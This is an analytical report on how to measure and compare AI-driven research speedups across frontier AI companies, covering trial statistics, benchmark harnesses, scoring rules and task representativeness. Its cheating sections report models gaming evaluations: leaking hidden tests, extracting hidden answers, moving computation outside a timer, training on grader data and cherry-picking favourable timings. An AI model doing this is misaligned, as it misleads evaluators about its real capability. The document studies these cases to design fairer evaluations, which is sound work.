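Completion times vary widely and a few tasks take very long, so the analysis uses logarithms. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of log completion time and each arm has $n$ tasks, a company's measured log uplift has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. The difference between two companies' log uplifts has twice that, $4\sigma^2/n$. To detect a difference between uplifts $U_A$ and $U_B$, each arm at each company needs

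$$n = \frac{4\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{(\ln U_B - \ln U_A)^2}$$

The $z$ terms are 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Assume that $\sigma = 1$, so that a task one standard deviation above the typical one takes about 2.7 times as long. Telling 1.5x from 2x then requires

$$n = \frac{4 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln 2 - \ln 1.5)^2} \approx \frac{31.4}{0.083} \approx 380$$

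That is 760 tasks at each company and 1,520 in total, compared with 246 in METR's first trial. Other questions need very different numbers:

| Question | $\sigma$ | Significance | Tasks per arm, per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one company's uplift 3x, as staff say, or 1.5x? | 1 | 5% | 33 |
| Does one company have 1.5x and another 2x? | 1 | 5% | 380 |
| The same | 1 | 0.5% | 640 |
| The same | 0.62 | 5% | 145 |
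| Does one company have 1.5x and another 1.6x? | 1 | 5% | 7,500 |

The first row shows why a small batch of tasks without AI is enough to check a company's claim. It uses $2\sigma^2$ instead of $4\sigma^2$ because only one company is involved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the stricter 0.5% level for new claims about AI's effects. That level is also useful here because five companies make ten pairs, and testing each pair at 0.5% keeps the chance of finding any false difference below 5%.

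The assumed $\sigma$ matters a great deal. The confidence interval from METR's first trial implies a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.62 after the regression adjusted for the developers' forecasts, which would cut 380 to about 145. The trial's tasks were mostly short, however, and it is probably harder to forecast how long research tasks take.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats every task as independent, although people differ in how much AI helps them. Suppose log uplift varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that a person one standard deviation above the average gains 1.35 times as much as the average person. With 100 participants at each company, each arm would then need about 460 tasks instead of 380. With 20 participants, each arm would need about 2,600, because a small sample might by chance contain mostly people whom AI helps a lot. Large numbers of tasks can't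 make up for too few people. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, so each company would need a trial about as large as a typical published one.

The trial would take a considerable but not prohibitive amount of each company's staff time. If a task takes a day in the control arm and half a day with current AI, 380 tasks per arm would take 570 working days, or about six days each for 95 people. These would be some of the company's most sought-after staff, and the trial would take the same amount of time again every six months.

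### Correcting the staff's own figures

Staff surveys are cheap enough to run every month, and the trial could be used to correct them between rounds. Suppose that staff at company A say AI makes them 3x faster, and the trial finds 1.5x. At company B, staff say 2x and the trial finds 1.6x. Both the surveys and the trials compare current AI with no AI. The correction factor on the log scale is

$$k = \frac{\ln U_{\text{trial}}}{\ln U_{\text{staff}}}$$

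and a later staff figure $R$ becomes $R^k$.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report, first round | 3x | 2x |
| Trial result, first round | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| Correction factor $k$ | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Later staff report | 4x | 3x |
| Corrected later figure | 1.7x | 2.1x |

Company A appears to be ahead in both surveys, and the correction puts B ahead.

The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. With 380 tasks per arm, the 95% confidence interval for A's trial result runs from about 1.3x to 1.7x, and the correction widens the uncertainty. The corrected ranges are roughly 1.4x to 2.0x for A and 1.7x to 2.6x for B. The difference between them is not significant at the 5% level, even if the surveys have no error. An evaluator could fairly say that B is probably ahead, but not that the trial has shown it.

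The correction could use plain ratios instead of logs. Multiplying the reports by the first round's ratio, 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, gives 2.0x and 2.4x. The order still reverses, but A's figure is noticeably higher than with logs. Logs keep a report of 1x, meaning no gain, at 1x, whereas the plain ratio would turn it into a slowdown at both companies. But logs fail when staff report a gain and the trial finds a loss. In METR's first trial, developers believed they had a 1.25x uplift and the measurement was 0.84x, which makes $k$ about −0.78. A later report of 4x would then become 0.34x, and larger reported gains would produce larger estimated slowdowns.

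Both methods fail if the staff's bias changes between surveys. Suppose A's staff read the trial result, realise how far off they were, and answer the next survey more carefully. Meanwhile a new model raises their real uplift to 3x, and they report 4x. The old correction still gives 1.7x, which is too low by a factor of 1.8. If B's staff haven't changed and B's real uplift is 2.1x, the calibration wrongly puts B ahead of A, although the uncorrected survey had the order right.

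Something like this is likely to happen, because publishing a trial may change the bias it measured, as METR's 2025 result may have done among its own staff. Other changes could push the bias the opposite way. Guesses about working without AI may become less accurate as fewer people remember doing it, and staff who know that outsiders will correct their figures may adjust their answers to compensate.

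The evaluator can check for drift by recalculating $k$ in every round. If $k$ stays about the same for two or three rounds in a row, correcting the surveys in between is reasonable. In the example, A's $k$ would move from 0.37 to 0.79 within six months. Outsiders should then rely on the trial result alone, even though it will be months old by the time the next one arrives.

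## Reference tasks with human baselines

The alternative to repeated trials is a set of reference tasks, for which skilled people set the baseline once.

### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, was an early suite of this kind. Its seven environments were self-contained machine learning engineering tasks, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster, and each had a numerical score. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts.

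The environments scored different things, so METR put them on one scale. The starting code that every participant received counts as 0 and a strong reference solution counts as 1:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{reference}} - x_{\text{start}}}$$

If the starting code has an error of 2.0 and the reference solution has an error of 1.0, an attempt with an error of 1.4 scores 0.6. An attempt that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

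With a two-hour budget, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The same suite could therefore be used to claim that either agents or experts do better, depending on the time allowed. These ratios compare scores and don't measure how much faster either group worked. For example, a score of 0.04 is four times a score of 0.01, but both are close to no progress.

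Those agents are now about two years old. In 2026 METR found that when progress is easy to verify, as in optimization, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. RE-Bench's environments mostly fit that description, so on most of them today's models probably outperform the experts who had eight hours. The normalized scale and the comparison at several time budgets are still worth copying.

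### Anthropic's training-code task

Until at least April 2026, Anthropic gave each model it released the same exercise. The model received code that trains a small AI model and had to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrote the code, ran it, timed it and tried again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

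The system card for Mythos Preview (the report a company publishes alongside a model) has scores for two models in between, and for other tasks in the same suite. Anthropic also estimates how much skilled human work certain scores represent:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code (average) | 16.5x | 34x | 51.9x | over 4x: 4–8 hours |
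| Speed up a kernel, a small core program (best) | 252x | 190x | 399x | 4x: 1 hour; 200x: 8 hours; 300x: 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3: 40 hours |
| Write a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90%: 40 hours |

The last column shows that a multiple means little by itself, since eight hours of skilled work gives 200x on the kernel, while four to eight hours gives 4x on the training code.

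The 52x figure compares two versions of a program, whereas uplift compares two amounts of human time. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. Specialists have probably been tuning a frontier company's production code for years. If only a 10% speedup remained possible there, the same skill would produce 1.1x.

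The ratio of 52x to 4x also doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person at this task, because the person's 4x came from a limited number of hours, and more hours would have brought more speed. If every further fourfold gain took as long as the first, a person would need 2.85 times as long to reach 52x ($\ln 52 / \ln 4$), or roughly 11 to 23 hours. Later gains are usually harder to find, so a person would probably need longer than that, but Anthropic gives human times only for the 4x speedup.

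Amdahl's law limits the gain further. If tuning code took up 5% of a researcher's time, doing it instantly would make them about 1.05 times as fast.

Acceleration would be smaller than uplift even if the AI sped up all research work. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported translated into less than 2x on overall progress, and that reaching 2x would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Suppose that progress grows as a power of uplift, $P = U^{\lambda}$. (That form is an assumption, and Anthropic gives only these rough figures.) If an uplift of 40x gives 2x, then

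$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19$$

and the reported 4x gives about 1.3x. Putting in 52x, as if Mythos Preview really did make every part of research 52 times faster, gives only about 2.1x.

The task is more useful for like-for-like comparison, as Anthropic points out. Every Claude model started from the same code, so the rise from 3x to 52x reflects a real improvement at this kind of work. To compare companies this way, an evaluator would have to hold several things fixed besides the code.

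### The harness

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, which is unrelated to AI R&D. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

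Those are the best results from each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. At the same "high" setting, the Standard harness gave 54.8% and the adapter gave 99.9%. With reasoning set to "none", the adapter still gave 96.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

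OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its argument is reasonable. Its models are trained with their reasoning retained and customers use them that way, so a harness that discards the reasoning doesn't test the models as they are used.

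ARC Prize also has a good reason for keeping the Standard harness, since a minimal interface that favours no provider allows a fair comparison between companies. It now plans to publish both scores with labels, and an evaluator of AI R&D should do the same. The evaluator should check a company's claim about its own research with that company's harness, and rank different companies' models with a common one.

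The choice of harness (also called a scaffold) can reverse the ranking of two models. On Anthropic's kernel task, Opus 4.6 reached 190x with the standard harness and 427x with an experimental one, while the newer Mythos Preview reached 399x with the standard harness.

A human baseline also depends on how people are tested and scored. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level. Leaving out the people who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the benchmark's efficiency measure, so "human level" could mean solving every game or scoring 48%. Setting a baseline for research tasks likewise involves choosing whom to recruit, what tools to allow them and whether to count failed attempts.

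### How to count cheating

Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to find its 50% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

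| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Whether OpenAI's model ranks ahead of Anthropic's depends entirely on the scoring rule.

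In an invented example, a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in four attempts, failing honestly in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. The time horizon depends on where success falls to 50%, so this task would lie beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

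Each of the rules can skew the estimate. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate what the model can do, because it might have succeeded on some of them without cheating. Discarding those attempts removes more data from some tasks than from others. In METR's case, it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

Evaluators already follow different rules for scoring runs in which a model cheats. In Anthropic's training-code task, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timer and moved the computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores, while METR's standard rule would have counted them as failures. The drawback of excluding them is that attempts to cheat don't lower a model's score.

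When there is time, closing the loophole and running the task again is better than marking the answer wrong. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected its scores on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, after finding more cases where the model had reached answers in unintended ways. For one score, Anthropic marked three of these answers wrong without running the problems again. For another, it blocked the leaks and reran 11 problems. The model still got eight right, so marking all 11 wrong would have been a mistake in most cases.

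METR also believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat. Companies would therefore need to receive identical instructions, and the evaluator would need an equally good chance of catching cheating by every model. Otherwise, a model that cheats more subtly would score better.

### Budgets and luck

The reversal in RE-Bench's results between two hours and 32 hours is a reason to publish scores at several budgets. Deciding what the budget should limit is harder. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra cost $26,098 at the maximum reasoning setting and $49,791 with the setting at "none", so limiting reasoning did not limit spending. Equal token budgets may not be fair either. CoBench is an internal test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on it, although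 Anthropic's impression is that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations on the same token budget.

For speed tasks the evaluator should also fix the hardware, since code that runs 52 times faster on one processor may gain much less on another. A cap on total cost and elapsed time is probably the simplest rule for everything else. Evaluators can get even simple settings wrong. Anthropic discovered that a bug had limited models with a million-token context window (the text a model can take in at once) to 200,000 tokens, and it had to rerun the suite for Opus 4.6.

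A larger budget also gives an AI more chances to get a lucky timing. In one internal session, Mythos Preview finished optimizing a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a favourable timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. The 1.4% gap would matter when comparing two companies with close scores. The evaluator can avoid the problem by timing each final program many times on its own machine and taking the median.

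Better disclosure would at least let readers see these differences. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list what companies should report about a test, including the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty, results under alternative conditions, and how the company recruited its human baseline. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but they think extending it to AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put out for comment a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Two companies could follow both documents and still run different tests.

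### Leakage and saturation

A reference task loses its value if models have trained on it or on something very similar. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR tested it on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in training a small language model quickly. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized the models' training specifically for such tasks. If so, the score would overstate how good the model is at AI R&D in general, and a company that hadn't trained its models this way would look further behind than it was.

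Answers can also leak during a test. On Anthropic's forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting model on it. Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator also has to store the answers where the model being tested can't reach them.

Saturation is a more basic problem, which Anthropic has acknowledged. It wrote in the Mythos Preview card that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest". It had already stopped reporting the tasks with a maximum score because they no longer distinguished between recent models, and it did not run the suite on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it is less confident that the risk from automated R&D is low, in part because its most concrete tests have saturated.

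The training-code task has saturated in a different way from the tasks with a maximum score. Its scores could keep rising, but the human baseline stops at 4–8 hours. A model at 16x and a model at 52x both get the same reading on the human scale, namely "more than 4–8 hours". The task can still rank models, but it can no longer relate their scores to an amount of human work. (The compiler task had some room left, since Mythos Preview passed 77.2% of the tests and the 40-hour mark is 90%.)

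Longer baselines would help, but they are expensive. If three experts each spent 40 hours on each of 20 tasks, the work would take 2,400 hours and cost $360,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its 2025 trial, not including the cost of designing the tasks and checking the results. Tasks of 200 hours would cost five times as much and would take each expert five working weeks per task, during which the companies might release new models.

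Another option is to use harder tasks of the same length. In METR's assessment, Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on Sunlight, an open-ended research task that ends in a written report, and on a test of conceptual argument. These two tests require the most judgment of any in METR's set, which also makes their scoring harder to standardize. Anthropic's CoBench takes a third approach. It gives the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and the model has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and recent models score well below that. But no other company's model could take the test without seeing Anthropic's internal records.

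### A neutral holder of the tasks

An independent body could keep a set of private tasks and test every company's models on them. Each company would give the body access to a model at least a week before release. The body would test the model with a common harness, and again with the company's own tools if the company wanted. It would publish all the scores on release day, whatever they were. Companies could also give the body internal tests to run on their rivals' models.

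Anthropic's training-code task would be a good first candidate because it is small, self-contained and already has a human baseline, though a short one. The body would have to choose one processor, one budget and one timing method, and count cheating the same way for everyone. It should probably leave Anthropic's own models out of the ranking on that task, since the company has had the code for more than a year.

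Testing a model through a company's interface sends the task to the company's servers, so a private task stops being private the first time it is used. Contracts could forbid the company to keep the task, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. The body could instead hold back some tasks and introduce unused ones in each round. If a company's model scores 70% on tasks from earlier rounds and 50% on new ones of the same difficulty, while other companies' models score the same on both, the earlier tasks have probably leaked.

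The body would also need a steady supply of new tasks and new experts, and some changes to the tests would break the comparison with earlier years. Car safety testers handle this by treating ratings from different periods as not comparable. That is acceptable for cars, but an evaluator trying to detect a change in the speed of AI research needs results it can compare across several models. The evaluator could run old and new tasks side by side for one round, as long as the old ones hadn't saturated.

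Companies may also decide that a neutral score isn't worth the risk. A company that leads on its own tests has little reason to submit to someone else's. The testing body would also have to rely on each company to hand over its strongest model.

METR is the closest thing to such a body, and it still depends heavily on the companies' own numbers. When its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few of its own tests over ten working days. A neutral holder would need enough time and enough fresh tasks to reach a conclusion without company-supplied scores.

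## Whether standard tasks resemble a company's own research

Even with a neutral body, fresh tasks and strict scoring, a test would measure only performance on its own tasks. Its relevance to a company's claims depends on *representativeness*, which is how closely those tasks match the company's actual research.

### The objection and the reply

Frontier AI companies do different work, each with its own codebase and private tools. A company with more computing power can test an idea at full scale, while a smaller rival has to extrapolate from small experiments. Companies also prioritize different research. One may put most of its people on pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) and another on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Tasks about speeding up pre-training code would resemble much of the first company's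 research but little of the second's.

When the shared tasks don't resemble companies' own research, comparisons between companies suffer most. Suppose the measured uplift on the tasks is 4x at company A and 3x at company B. If the real gain is half the measured one at both, A leads by 2x to 1.5x. But if A's research resembles the tasks less than B's does, the real gain might be 40% of the measured one at A and 70% at B, and B would lead by 2.1x to 1.6x. Readers can't tell from the scores which case is true. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error isn't random and so wouldn't average out.

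Choosing tasks for a suite tends to make it less like a company's own research. Evaluators prefer work that is self-contained, takes hours and can be scored automatically, and they drop the rest. Companies may differ in how much of the dropped research they do.

Reference tasks could measure faster research without resembling a company's own work, just as the height of the mercury in a thermometer looks nothing like heat but gives the temperature because people know how the two are related and the relation doesn't change. Someone would have to measure both the test result and the real gain at the same company, and the relation between them would have to hold for the next model. Tracking one company over time requires only that its own relation stays stable, but ranking two companies requires either the same relation at both or a separate measurement at each.

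The companies' work may overlap. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that many of an AI researcher's tasks amount to jobs that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. Such jobs are probably similar everywhere. But how test scores relate to real work is still an open question. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists problems that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation regards as unsolved, including how well general measures of problem solving predict performance on specific tasks, and how to compare or combine different evaluations.

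### Open-ended research

If research were mostly a series of short jobs, agents that do those jobs well should get far with it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent received a central question from each paper without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission. In this test, which Kirgis and colleagues call a *shadow evaluation*, the agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

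One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and full web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with different companies' models.

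The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They mainly criticized the agents' judgment. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent failed to find a detector, then wrote a paper arguing that none could exist. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts,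 and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A poor harness doesn't seem to explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw most of the same problems. This agent did find a dataset with real changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began testing a candidate solution at scale.

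These results support the objection. The agents would have scored highly on a suite of engineering tasks, and those scores would have given no sign of the rejections. Two companies could get the same score on such a suite and gain very different amounts from their AI if one depends more on open-ended research.

The evidence covers only two questions, however, and newer models have since come out. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for thinking imminent recursive self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence. The verdicts were clear enough that these biases probably didn't decide them. A bigger gap is that Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined score. A company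 can profit from a dull change that makes training 2% cheaper, even if no conference would accept a paper about it. If most of a company's progress comes from such changes, engineering tasks would represent its work fairly well.

### OpenAI's results on its own tasks

OpenAI has published results on tasks that its researchers gave to agents during their work, so the tasks fit its research exactly. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. OpenAI reports that success rates generally increased in several groups from January to July 2026.

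More than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved human help, so the agents succeeded unaided on fewer than half of all the tasks of that length with a known outcome, whatever the success rate was. If the success rate were 80%, for example, they would have succeeded unaided on fewer than 40% of those tasks.

METR's standard rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, so the model should finish more than half of METR's 4–8 hour tasks alone. One explanation for the difference from OpenAI's figure is that real research tasks are messier than test tasks. But OpenAI's figure covers six months, which include older models, and METR doesn't regard 11.3 hours as a robust measurement. Also, when a researcher steps in to save time, a task the agent might have finished alone counts as assisted. Researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect agents to do well, though, which makes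 the agents look better.

The trend is also in dispute. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. OpenAI describes a general increase, which contradicts "flat" as a summary of the whole period. But it reports an increase in "several" groups, so Naam may be right about some of the others, and the text of the post doesn't give the size of the increase.

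Agents' success rate on delegated tasks could stay the same as the agents improve if researchers also give them vaguer tasks. OpenAI says that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length doesn't fully correct for this, since a six-hour task with a vague goal is harder than a six-hour bug fix.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. These are probably more often open-ended, since nobody can run a test of whether a research direction was a good choice. A company's own records can therefore over-represent easily checked work, much as a public benchmark does.

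### Passing the tests and passing review

Test scores are easier to compare with real usefulness in software, where METR has measured both on the same work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in METR's first developer trial. It passed the human-written tests for those tasks 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could have accepted as they were. The four that passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that people had originally taken on the tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

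METR picked tasks that already had good tests and warned that such tasks may be more clearly defined than ordinary work. Any suite with automatic scoring has this selection problem.

The model in that study is now very old. METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR expressed each model's approval rate as a share of 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate, for example, would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about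 half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

This study comes closest to testing whether the relation is known and stable. The size of the gap is fairly well known, since maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). The gap appeared in all three projects. An evaluator could have corrected a test score of 60% to roughly 36% and been about right for those projects at that time.

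There is much less evidence that the gap is stable. Overall it widened by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5, and the trend shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that were state of the art at release. The trend also differed between projects. The gap widened by 21.4 points a year in Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, and narrowed by 12.1 in scikit-learn, a machine learning library. Those two estimates are about 2.7 standard errors apart if they are independent. A correction learned from one project could therefore have been wrong for the other within a year.

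The gap also depended on whose model wrote the code. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so a correction based on Anthropic's models would probably have overstated the quality of OpenAI's code. An evaluator comparing companies would have to measure the gap separately for each one.

The study covers open-source maintenance, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after review. METR says that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The gap may be much smaller with current models, but if it shrinks faster for some companies' models than for others, there is more reason to measure it again each time.

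### Three ways to bring the tasks closer to the work

An evaluator could draw tasks from each company's own work, weight the results of a shared set of tasks to match each company's work, or combine shared tasks with local ones. Each option makes the results somewhat more representative of a company's research but somewhat harder to compare between companies. No published proposal appears to apply any of these options across several frontier companies, so the examples below are invented.

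The evaluator samples recent work at every company by the same rule. For example, it lists every piece of AI R&D that the company finished in the last three months and that took one person one to five working days, then draws 30 at random. For each one, it restores the code and data to the day before the work began and gives the company's AI the original request. The people who did the original work grade the AI's result. Anthropic's CoBench already uses snapshots of past work, and the shadow evaluations show that researchers can grade an AI's attempt at their own question.

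Testing a company's AI on the company's own research tasks is the best way to check its claim about itself, but the worst way to rank companies. If company A's AI completes 60% of A's tasks and company B's AI completes 45% of B's tasks, B's tasks may be harder.

The common rule can even create that difference. Suppose a job would take ten days without AI. At a company with an uplift of 4x, it takes 2.5 days and enters the sample, but at a company with 1.5x, it takes 6.7 days and stays out. The more automated company is then tested on harder jobs and looks worse than it is. Defining the range by time without AI would fix this, but someone would have to guess those times. A sample of finished work also omits abandoned projects, where a test of research judgment might be most useful. The sampled tasks would be confidential, so outsiders couldn't inspect them.

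**Weighting a shared set.** Here every company's AI does the same tasks, and the evaluator combines the results according to how much of each kind of work the company does. If $w_k$ is the share of time that work of type $k$ would take without AI, and $u_k$ is the uplift measured on that type, the company's overall uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k / u_k}$$

This extends Amdahl's law to several types of work. In the example below, the two companies have the same uplifts on the shared tasks but different mixes of work.

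| Type of work | Uplift at both companies | Share of A's work | Share of B's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 5x | 60% | 30% |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 2x | 20% | 20% |
| Choosing, designing and analysing | 1.25x | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall uplift** | | **2.6x** | **1.8x** |

The weighted figure describes each company's research better, but differences between companies no longer reflect only their AI. A is ahead here only because it does more coding. If A's mix later changed to B's, its uplift would fall from 2.6x to 1.8x even though its AI was just as good. To keep the companies comparable, the evaluator can also publish each company's result under one fixed mix. With 45% coding, 20% running and 35% choosing, designing and analysing, both companies would get 2.1x.

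The weights would be hard to collect. OpenAI's breakdown of tokens by phase of research is a poor guide to how long the work would take people. A better source would be the software Chan and colleagues propose, which automatically tracks how researchers spend their time, although they note that it raises privacy concerns. The software would record time spent *with* AI, so the evaluator would have to use the ordinary weighted average of the uplifts instead of the formula above.

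Companies could also report a mix of work that suits them, and an accurate mix may soon be out of date. In one week in August, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, its reinforcement learning work cut the computing power it used on Astra-class models by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Weighting also doesn't correct for differences within each type of work, so a shared coding task may still be nothing like the code at either company.

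**A shared core plus a local part.** Every company's AI does the same core tasks, and each also does tasks sampled from its own company's work. The evaluator reports the two results separately:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on core tasks | 3.0x | 2.5x |
| Uplift on local tasks | 1.5x | 2.4x |
| Local result divided by core result | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Company A leads on the core tasks, the only ones that allow a direct comparison between companies. The last row estimates how gains on the core tasks relate to gains on a company's own work, which the thermometer argument depends on. A's gain on the core tasks is twice the gain it sees on its own work, while B's two gains are nearly equal. As with the correction of staff surveys, the evaluator could rely on this ratio, and skip the local tasks for a while, only if it held steady from round to round.

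The ratio is ambiguous, since A's could be low either because the core tasks fit its work badly or because its local sample happened to be hard. Averaging the core and local results into a single score would also be a mistake. The geometric mean is 2.1x for A and 2.4x for B, so B would rank higher because of tasks the two companies didn't share.

Including local tasks makes companies harder to compare mostly because the core result becomes less precise. If half of a fixed number of tasks are local, the confidence interval for the core result is about 1.4 times as wide. To distinguish a 1.5x speedup at one company from a 2x speedup at another, a trial would still need roughly 380 core tasks per arm at each company, plus the local tasks. Even so, combining core and local tasks is probably the best of the three options, because it measures how well the shared tasks fit each company instead of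 assuming that they do.

The core should also include some open-ended questions, or it will miss the work that the agents failed at in the shadow evaluations. The evaluator could give every company's AI the same unpublished question and have the original authors grade all the papers without knowing which company's AI wrote each one. The same graders' preferences for particular approaches would then at least apply to every company.

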